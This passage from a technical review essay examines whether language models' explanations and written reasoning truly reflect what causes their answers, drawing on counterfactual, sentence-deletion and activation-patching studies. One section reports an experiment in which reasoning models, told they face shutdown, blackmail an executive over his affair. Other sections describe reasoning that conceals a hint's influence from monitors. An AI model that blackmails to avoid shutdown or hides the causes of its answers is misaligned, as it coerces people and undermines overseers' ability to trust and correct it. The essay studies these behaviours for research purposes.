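The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that the feature led to the behaviour. One tool's output included an explicit statement of this for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The result isn't evidence against methods such as activation patching, which change the network's internal state. The researchers excluded them because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude was supposed to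 predict.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A bank could more easily ask its lending model what the applicant would have needed for approval, then pass on the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are true. An answer is *valid* if the change it describes reverses the model's decision when someone submits the altered input afresh. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have done so, much as Lewis looked to the closest possible world.

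In one study, researchers asked seven models to predict income, house prices and heart disease from only two to four facts per case. With so few facts, they could run each model on every possible combination and find exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the models for changes that would reverse a decision. The changes the models suggested nearly always reversed it, but were much larger than necessary. Asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum area and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income task, the average share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%.

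A model can achieve validity or minimality alone without knowing where its decision changes. Suppose a lending model approves people who earn at least £31,000, and an applicant earns £28,000. "You would have needed £100,000" is valid but nearly useless. "You would have needed £29,000" proposes a small change but is false, and it could lead her to apply again and be refused. A larger change is more likely to pass the threshold, but it also overshoots by more if it does. Only a model that can predict its own decisions can reliably answer £31,000.

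Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The stronger models could measure distances correctly, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. The models' decisions were also consistent enough to predict. When the researchers reworded one task 50 times, 91.4% of the invalid answers remained invalid under every wording. None of 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning addressed what the model would decide about the altered case. Prompting it to consider this raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

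A more recent study is more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to reverse their own classifications of film reviews and sentence pairs by making small edits to the texts. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edited texts generally stayed close to the originals. The 2025 study had found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its performance.

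The two sets of results are compatible. A model needs little knowledge of itself to reverse its verdict on a film, because changing "terrible" to "great" would reverse almost any reader's verdict. But common knowledge doesn't include the exact blood pressure at which a particular model starts to predict heart disease. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how similar the original and edited texts were, since nobody can search every possible review for the smallest edit that works. Some of their edits may have been much larger than necessary. Their models ranged from about 1 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect of size than the 2025 study, whose open models all had at least 27 billion.

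Kalyvas and colleagues found that when a model first had to identify the key evidence for its decision and then edit that evidence, its edits were smaller and better matched human judgements of the evidence, but they reversed the decision less often. Asking for reasons made the models' explanations more plausible but less faithful, the combination Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

A company that gives people counterfactual explanations, as the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, should therefore find them by rerunning its model with different input data rather than asking the model for them.

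### Explanations that help people predict

These failures don't make self-explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a related case. If a model says that it rejected heart disease because a patient is young, we might expect a different answer for an older patient. They collected 7,000 pairs of related questions from existing datasets on health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted the answers of 18 models, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

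$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.3. Every model's explanations helped, and the best removed about a third of the observers' errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, so the explanations contained some information about the model that wrote them, beyond sensible remarks about the question.

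This is the best evidence that ordinary self-explanations are informative, and it doesn't rely on hints. But explanations that are informative on average can still fail seriously in individual cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not take an active step that causes harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose to take such a step, yet its explanations never mentioned gender.

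As with the lending models, an explanation can predict well without giving the actual cause. The score also depends on which cases the observers have to predict. CHIVE is designed to collect surprising behaviour, and when Karvonen and colleagues ran it on reasoning models, they found many cases whose causes were hard to predict even from the chain of thought.

### Training models to explain themselves better

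If good explanations help people predict what a model will do, developers can reward a model for writing them. Hase and Potts call this *counterfactual simulation training*. The model answers a question with a hint, and another model reads its reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the hint's influence, with up to ten tries to make the prediction right. Training then favours the successful reasoning and discourages the misleading version. The model can still follow hints, as long as its reasoning shows that it did.

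A monitor reading the models' reasoning became better at detecting the influence of hints, by about 35 points on a score that also penalises false alarms. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance. The improvement in detecting hints also did not carry over to hints *against* an answer. The models seem to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, which is useful if that is the kind we are worried about.

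Like the hint experiment, the reward misses a cause when the answer would have been the same without it. Suppose a model copies the hinted answer but would have reached it alone. If it truthfully writes that it relied on the professor, the reader may wrongly predict that it would answer differently without the hint. The training would then penalise an accurate report of what caused the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues used a wider range of examples. They showed two Qwen models transcripts of the models' own behaviour and trained them to predict whether particular edits would change it. Both models improved substantially, including on hint questions and a source of prompts that they had not trained on. On new CHIVE cases, they were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weaker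 models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

A model might predict itself well because it has access to its own internal state, or because it has learned facts about its behaviour that any model could learn. To tell which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model's behaviour was just as predictable to the other as to itself, so they found no sign of special access.

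*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Its method gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the model did. Part of the training uses edits made with the CHIVE procedure. On tests for behaviour such as flattery and cheating, the observer averaged 0.907, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two larger models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

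That gap probably overstates the benefit of access. A different outside model, without this training, scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained outsiders were a weak comparison. The tasks also differ, because Karvonen and colleagues asked what would happen after an edit, which a model's present state may not reveal, while the observer mostly had to recognise something the model had already done. A model could have special access to whether it has just lied but be no better than an outsider at predicting what it would have said if the question had been different.

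## Changing the written reasoning to test whether it matters

To test whether a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote beforehand, researchers change that reasoning, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes.

### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the basic methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 samples of one model's reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, then changed the samples in four ways:

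| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | Whether the model needed the rest |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there | Whether the model uses what the text says |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Whether the extra computation helps without any content |
| Reword the reasoning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |

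Every extra token gives a model more computation before it answers, so reasoning might help regardless of its content. If so, replacing the reasoning with a string of dots should help too, but the dots didn't raise accuracy. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the wording probably didn't carry useful information beyond its meaning. Both results suggest that the content of the reasoning helped, at least for a 2023 model whose reasoning averaged four sentences.

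How much the reasoning mattered varied widely between tests. It changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. The effect on answers had little relation to the effect on accuracy. In a test of logical reasoning, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other test except algebra.

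In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model clearly used the altered text, because it then calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

In all eight tests, adding mistakes to the written reasoning changed more answers than cutting steps did. This raises an old problem in testing causation, which is what to put in place of the removed event. A cut only removes a step, while a mistake replaces it with something misleading, which may change the answer even if the model could have reached it without the step. A change after a mistake therefore shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that the original step caused the original answer.

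An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Lanham and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's conclusion was already inevitable before it wrote the reasoning. But a model that would have answered correctly without reasoning may still have got its answer from the reasoning, just as A's shot killed the dictator although B was ready to fire. The researchers offered each test only as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

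*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all of the reasoning with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A single "..." allows almost no extra computation, so the replacement removes both the content of the reasoning and the computation it allowed. The paper applies the test to cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it. A changed answer shows that the reasoning mattered, but reasoning can matter a great deal and still leave out the hint.

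### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the but-for test to single sentences. For each answer, they deleted one sentence of the reasoning, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked again. They also showed it the question with each sentence on its own. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that lead to the same answer alone. The score is

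$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

If deleting two of six sentences would change the answer, and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. They tested 16 models, with these results for some of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.863 |
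| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely, while most of the other models write reasoning that is only decorative. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The low scores don't support this conclusion. Suppose a model writes five sentences about a film review, each of which would be enough for the answer "negative". Deleting one leaves four, so the answer stays the same and necessity is 0. Sufficiency is 1, which makes the other factor in the score 0 too. Two merging fires would also score zero, though the NESS test counts both as causes. The test would likewise count all five sentences as causes if each contributed to the answer. A model that ignored its reasoning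 and answered from the review would get the same score.

The researchers' tests of sufficiency can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the model could still see the question or review. If a model answers "negative" after seeing the review and one sentence of the reasoning, either one may have been enough to produce that answer.

Basu and Chakraborty did consider the objection that a model might have several routes to its answer. They reason that if there are $k$ independent routes, each sufficient, deleting one sentence can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. It follows that

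$$k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, so it had at most 1,000 routes. The paper treats this upper limit as a lower limit and dismisses redundancy as absurd. But two routes also satisfy the bound, and two are enough to make necessity zero, because deleting any one sentence leaves one route intact. Qwen3.5-122B had a reported necessity of 0.0% on film reviews. If necessity is exactly zero, the bound sets no limit on the number of routes.

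Redundancy would explain one of the study's experiments well. When a made-up review contained a single clue, such as one negative word, deleting a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its answer only 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", deleting a sentence changed the answer 35% of the time. The researchers infer that conflicting clues make the model reason. But we would also expect this result if Claude used its reasoning in both cases, and only the single-clue reviews let it write several sentences that were each enough to produce the answer.

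Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest problem for the score. It solved 96% of the maths problems with reasoning and only 2% without, yet deleting any one sentence changed about 1% of its answers. If we accept these figures, the reasoning as a whole passes the but-for test for nearly every correct answer, but almost no single sentence does, as with the two hunters' shots. The question alone was not sufficient for the answer, but the question plus one sentence usually was, so the NESS test would count most of the sentences as causes, provided the model used them.

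Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and say that the structure of the reasoning helps while the content doesn't. To show that, they would need to replace the sentences with irrelevant ones and find that Kimi still got the answers right. The 94-point gap is also doubtful. On film reviews, Kimi scored 3% without reasoning, and 0% when the researchers gave stricter instructions about the format. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Kimi was probably failing to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

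The high scores may have a similar explanation. When o4-mini saw a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, it would have had to reverse itself nearly every time, despite seeing the review. More likely, many of its answers were missing or unreadable and were counted as changes. The researchers had already found one such error in a test of sorting news articles, where correcting the program that read the answers cut Claude's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

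Zhai, Yan and colleagues got very different results on the same maths problems in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026). They also deleted one step at a time and checked whether the rest still led to the correct answer. They found that none of 698 steps by DeepSeek-R1 were necessary, and only 11 of 248 by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs. Basu and Chakraborty report a necessity of 91% to 93% for two larger models also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The studies used different models and divided the text differently, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

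Even a perfect test that deletes one sentence and keeps the rest would miss some sentences that mattered. Suppose a model writes "a third of 60 is 20" and then "so 60 − 20 = 40 are left". If we delete only the first sentence, the model can still answer 40, because the second sentence already contains the 20. An intervention should let the rest of the system respond, so the model has to regenerate everything after the deleted sentence.

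### Ideas that come back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario that Anthropic had published. An AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it, and also that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and tested them a sentence at a time:

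1. Keep everything before the chosen sentence.
2. Let the model write a new sentence and continue to the end, 100 times.
3. Set aside the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the outcomes, which range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, with the outcomes when the original sentence was present.

This shows how the sentence changes the chance of blackmail. A replay with the same random draws would instead show what one particular run would have produced without the sentence.

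When we delete an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often writes it again. If we remove the sentence in which the model writes that Kyle's affair gives it leverage, it may write the same thing three sentences later. The later sentence is a backup cause, and it hides the effect of the deleted one just as Billy's rock hides the effect of Suzy's. On the simple measure above, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important.

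The researchers therefore checked whether the idea returned later in the text. Whenever a similar sentence appeared, they resampled from that point and checked again. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds its idea survives. They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never returned.

This is close to holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, as Halpern's definition does. However, Halpern intervenes to keep the backup inactive, whereas Macar and colleagues select runs in which it happened to stay inactive, and those runs may differ in other ways. The problem is worst for sentences that state a plan, which Macar and colleagues found especially important. A run in which the model never thinks of threatening Kyle is very unlikely to end with a threat. Planning to blackmail him is also so close to doing it that calling the plan a cause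 tells us little, much as writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" rather than a separate cause of it.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their absence then made almost no difference to the outcomes, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means that the two distributions are identical. Adding such sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail either. They seem to have had little to do with whether the model blackmailed Kyle, although a reader who saw them would naturally take them as the reason.

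This doesn't rule out that the models had a goal of surviving. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, and the network could have represented the goal internally without the model writing it down. We could test whether the threat of shutdown mattered by removing it from the emails. Macar and colleagues say they have no definitive evidence about self-preservation.

### Sentences the model would not have written

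The same study tested whether researchers can learn much by inserting their own sentences. It added sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. The inserted sentences had little effect on the final decision. The researchers also resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning at that point. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

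In the blackmail scenario, models continued as if no edit had been made after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Handwritten edits may therefore make reasoning look less important than it is. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted could have had the same problem, since a different model wrote them.

A language model calculates each token from the text so far, so a sentence can affect what follows only through its words. The resampled sentences must therefore have worked better because they differed from the handwritten ones in what they said or in how well they fitted the context, not because the model had really changed its mind. One handwritten pause reads "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", while what appears to be the resampled counterpart reads "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which is already a different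 plan. A stricter comparison would match the sentences more closely in meaning.

Text edits can also make reasoning look *more* important than it is. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) report in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that, on simple lookup problems, editing a step's text changed more answers than making the matching change inside the network.

### How a hint works through the text

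When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, the hint might have caused the answer directly, while the written reasoning was made up and had no effect. Or the hint might have influenced the reasoning, which then led to the answer.

To test whether the written reasoning matters, Macar and colleagues moved it from a prompt with a hint to one without. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its first sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on, after the original question with no hint, and let the model continue from each portion 100 times.

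The more of the text Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single false step. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the text itself must have raised the rate. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the chains they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

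Written reasoning can omit a cause that affects the answer through that reasoning. If a model's reasoning omits a professor's influence, it fails the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues, even though the answer depends on the reasoning. An engineer checking the text for false statements might not find any.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence about the hint than it first appears, because every transplanted chain had ended in the hinted answer. If the model had reached the same wrong answer by its own mistake, without the professor's hint, transplanting more of that reasoning would presumably also make the wrong answer more likely. The natural control is to transplant unhinted chains that ended in the same wrong answer. We would also need the reverse experiment, with the hint in the prompt and unhinted reasoning below it, to see how much the hint affects the answer directly.

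Another experiment in the study avoids selecting chains by their answers. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé. They sampled 500 chains of thought for each version and grouped the sentences by meaning. Some of the most common sentences that counted against candidates described them as overqualified. When the researchers compared names typical of Black women with names typical of White men, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

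That figure may be too high because it comes from a regression rather than from resampling. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" is almost perfectly correlated with rejection, but only because it states a decision that the earlier text has already led to. If some of the grouped sentences were like this, they would statistically account for part of the bias without causing it. The researchers note this difference between correlation and effect, and they used resampling to estimate the effect of each group of sentences separately.

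### Harder questions

Reasoning should matter more when a model can't answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by corrupting one step of the reasoning, deleting everything after it, and making the model continue from the error. They didn't ask for the answer in a new prompt because the model could then solve the problem from scratch. The same objection applies to Basu and Chakraborty's method.

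There were three possible results. The model could continue correctly as if the error weren't there, notice the error and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the last of these depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Model's accuracy before any error | Errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
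| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error doesn't explain the pattern. The same kinds of changes to numbers or operations led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. Among the exam subjects, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise between the two arithmetic tasks, from about 12% to 78%.

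By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model rarely followed the errors, at most 16.8% of the time on the three main tasks. It had still done worse than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu suggest that its training had taught it to check its work.

They write that if a model recovers from an error, the written reasoning did not causally determine its answer. This does not follow, especially when the model corrects itself in writing. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has obviously read the corrupted step. The error triggered a check that the original run may not have needed, as assassin B would have fired only if A had not, so the original step could still have produced the original answer.

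We can't determine from the data how often this happened, because the share of recoveries that the AI judge counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. Human readers mostly agreed with the judge when it used the instructions that led it to find few corrections. The share of errors that led to wrong answers was much more reliable, because it depended mainly on the final answer.

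The researchers also kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On a hard test, the model will have barely got more of these right, and almost any disturbance might change those answers. This could exaggerate the difference between tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same trend appears within a single exam format.

The results help reconcile the earlier findings. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning affected few answers to easy science questions, and that smaller models often depended on it more than larger ones. Both make sense if a model depends on its reasoning mainly near the limit of what it can do. But a model may use its reasoning on an easy question even when it could answer without it, so tests on easy questions are weaker evidence of whether the reasoning produced the answer.

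### Reasoning that could have been shorter

Zhai and colleagues measured how early four reasoning models could have stopped. They cut off each correct chain of thought after its first step, its second, and so on, and found the earliest cut at which the model gave the right answer. Across two sets of maths problems, they could remove the last 61% to 93% of the steps on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains.

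In one example, a model wrote 86 steps about the domain of $\log x^2$, though the first was enough. The other 85 rephrased the argument and questioned what "log" meant. In another, a model used 45 steps to convert a number between bases, and all of them were necessary. The share of steps that could be cut was generally smaller on harder problems. For the smallest model, it fell from an average of 73% on the easiest level to 46% on the hardest.

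The measure can overstate redundancy, because it stops at the first correct answer even if the model would have changed its answer after another step. More importantly, a step that a model doesn't need to get the answer *again* may still have helped it get there the first time. The last few steps alone were also often enough to produce the right answer. With QwQ-32B, the final twentieth of the reasoning always gave the right answer in a sample of 120 chains, probably because a chain usually ends by stating its conclusion. But the model had all its earlier steps in context when it wrote that conclusion.

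Zhai and colleagues blame the extra steps on training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. This explanation is plausible, but their proof that such training makes endless reasoning optimal is mistaken. In their mathematical model, a problem requires $K$ successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$. A policy that keeps trying until it has $K$ successes and then stops always solves the problem, in an average of $K/p$ attempts.

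Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Pearl's probabilities to choose which steps to keep. Their method in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* begins with a chain of thought that gives the correct answer, then takes each step in turn:

1. Replace the step with an alternative.
2. Let a model continue from there several times, without repeating the removed step or anything that followed from it.
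3. Have another model judge whether each new chain is sound.
4. Keep the original step if enough of the new chains fail.

The second instruction prevents the deleted idea from returning, so it does much the same job as the repeated resampling in *Thought Branches*.

The share of failures estimates the probability that the step was both necessary and sufficient. Experiments usually give only a range for this probability, as they did with the hints, but the range shrinks to a single number if the original chain always leads to the correct answer. Yu and colleagues assume that it does, but they check this with only one run, so a chain that leads to the correct answer only 80% of the time could pass the check.

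One version of the method cut the average chain on GSM8K from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure uses the correct answers to decide what to keep. After training on the shortened chains, a small DeepSeek model used fewer than half as many steps on a set of new competition problems, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. On the hardest competition problems, the same version that shortened the GSM8K chains cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

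A shortened chain may not be a better explanation, because it can leave out a cause. Suppose the lending model that checks income and debts separately writes "low income" and "a recent default", either of which is enough for a refusal. The method would replace "low income", find that the model still refuses because of the default, and drop "low income". It would then keep the default, because no other reason for the refusal is left. The shortened chain gives a sufficient reason and nothing superfluous, but it leaves out one of the two causes, and which one depends only on the order in which the model wrote them.

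## Redundant causes inside the network

One lending model may refuse an applicant because of both a low income and a recent default, while another stops checking once it finds the default. The two models differ only internally. A language model's network has many layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and neurons, which process the information at each word. Each head or neuron adds its output to a running total that later parts of the network use as input.

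Researchers can test these parts by activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" and not "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the part's activation, which is the value it takes on that input.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and measure how strongly it prefers "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again with the recorded activation in place, and let the rest of the network respond.

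If the preference for "is" shrinks, it depended on that part. This is a but-for test with an explicit contrast between the part's value for a singular subject and its value for a plural one.

The result can depend on the replacement values. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested twelve neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Giving them the values they had on questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because those values hardly varied from one question to another. So the answer depended on the neurons being active, but they seem to have held no information about the particular city.

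Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) did this in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* to a model that had to spot an illogical statement, and the model became about equally likely to give either answer. The noise probably disrupted its processing of the whole task rather than removing one piece of information.

### Removing and restoring

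Patching works in two directions, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into an otherwise normal run to test whether the normal value was necessary. Denoising puts a normal value into an otherwise corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient. "Sufficient" here means only that the value is enough given the rest of the corrupted run.

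Removing parts of a network and restoring them are tests that each miss some causes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this using logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. If a part responds when either of two earlier parts is active (an OR gate), removing only one of them changes nothing, but restoring either one is enough. If the part needs both (an AND gate), removing either one stops it, but restoring only one does nothing. They recommend running both tests, since most searches only remove parts.

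We can tell the two lending models apart by restoring activations. Suppose we know which part of each network becomes active when the income is too low. In the model that checks income and debts separately, that part was active when the model refused the applicant. If we copy its activation into a run for someone with no problems, the model refuses that person too. In the model that stopped at the default, the corresponding part was inactive, so copying its activation changes nothing. It is hard to find the part that checks income, because nobody labels the parts of a network.

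### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that researchers who study networks this way have adopted Lewis's counterfactual theory along with its problems. Most of them remove one part at a time, so they systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons both activate a third, and either alone could push it almost to its maximum. Removing either one makes little difference, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. A search that permanently deletes parts as it goes will drop whichever neuron it tests first and keep the other, so the result depends on the order of testing, as it does with the shortened chains of thought.

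Dependence in networks is also often not transitive, as in the case of the boulder and the hiker. One neuron may strongly affect a second that strongly affects the output, yet the first may have no effect on the output because its influence through other routes cancels the change. Mueller thinks we can trust such a chain if all of the first neuron's influence on the output passes through the second. Single neurons and heads are rarely such bottlenecks, because so many others operate alongside them.

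An earlier study of a small model, Pythia 70M, found a pattern of activity that helps to continue lists such as "1, 2, 3". The study's diagram showed nothing leading to this pattern, because the diagram included only parts that affected the final output. Mueller treated the pattern itself as the outcome and found earlier steps that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These steps help to explain how the model does the task, but a diagram of every part that affects another part would be too large to understand. Mueller's search also found a pattern that responded to numbers in citations, which may reflect the test examples more than how the model counts.

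### Backup heads

The best-known redundant parts are in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should name Mary as the recipient, and three primary attention heads help to write her name. Removing all three changes the score gap between "Mary" and the competing name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals do in total.

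Researchers saw something similar in 2023 when they removed a layer from a model and later layers made up for the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Mueller classifies both as preemption, with the backup as the assassin who holds his fire. He also writes that removing parts one at a time would reveal the primary and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, the test would miss the primary too, because removing it would not change the output, just as the victim would still die if the first assassin had not fired.

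Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part in the intact model may not distinguish a fully dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the primaries in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular primaries.

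They also removed the primaries while holding the backup heads their method had identified at their values in the intact model. The model's preference for "Mary" then fell sharply. Halpern's 2015 definition requires this intervention, and the result shows that the primaries were a cause, or at least part of one. However, the method can only complete a causal account that already identifies the primaries.

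Mueller proposes more general remedies: testing sets of parts, using more varied inputs, and forcing inactive parts to become active to see whether the behaviour appears. The last test would count a dormant backup as a cause, because forcing it to act would produce the behaviour. This helps map everything the network could use, but it is the wrong result if we want to know what produced a particular answer, since poisoned tea would also have killed Mary if someone had made her drink it.

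### Backups or counterweights?

These parts may be active all the time, rather than waiting as backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that they push against the main signal. When researchers remove the signal, they also remove the resistance to it, and this looks like a backup switching on.

To test this, they varied the main signal gradually in four models that were judging statements true or false. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its actual value, 0 for neutral and −1 for the value it would have had for the opposite statement, they found that another part's contribution to the right answer was roughly

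$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$, so it contributes more as the signal gets weaker. A backup that switched on at some threshold would produce a flat line followed by a jump. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

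The proportion of counterweights may not be typical of these networks, because the researchers chose parts associated with words for truth and falsity. The straight line is more convincing, since it also predicted results at intermediate strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. But the mechanism may not be the same everywhere. In another model, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time. Backup heads then contributed more, while the contribution of heads that suppress copying fell towards zero, so both kinds of compensation seem to have occurred together.

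The main signal was a cause on both accounts, but they disagree about what the other part did in the original run. A dormant backup did nothing, whereas a counterweight was already making the right answer less likely, so "preemption" is a poor description of the counterweight case.

Some behaviour may have little or no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the parts that four models used to recognise whether something is alive, then searched again and found no other small group of parts that could do the same. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over a large part of the network.

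### Looking for true overdetermination

As of Mueller's 2024 paper, nobody had shown that large language models contain parts that act at the same time and are each sufficient for the same effect. He pointed out that effects inside a network usually add up, so removing one part still makes a measurable difference. Similarly, removing one vote from an 11–0 election changes the count but not the winner. Researchers can therefore find some causes they would otherwise miss by measuring the scores behind an answer instead of just checking whether the answer changes.

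The clearest evidence since then comes from Chen and colleagues' study of logic gates in GPT-2 small. They looked for connections that mattered when restored but not when removed. Removing one such connection had little effect, as expected of an OR gate. The restored values came from normal runs, so these connections must already have been active, unlike a dormant backup. The connections also tended to come from parts of the network that did the same job. But GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the method of sorting connections assumes that searching by restoring and searching by removing should find equally many.

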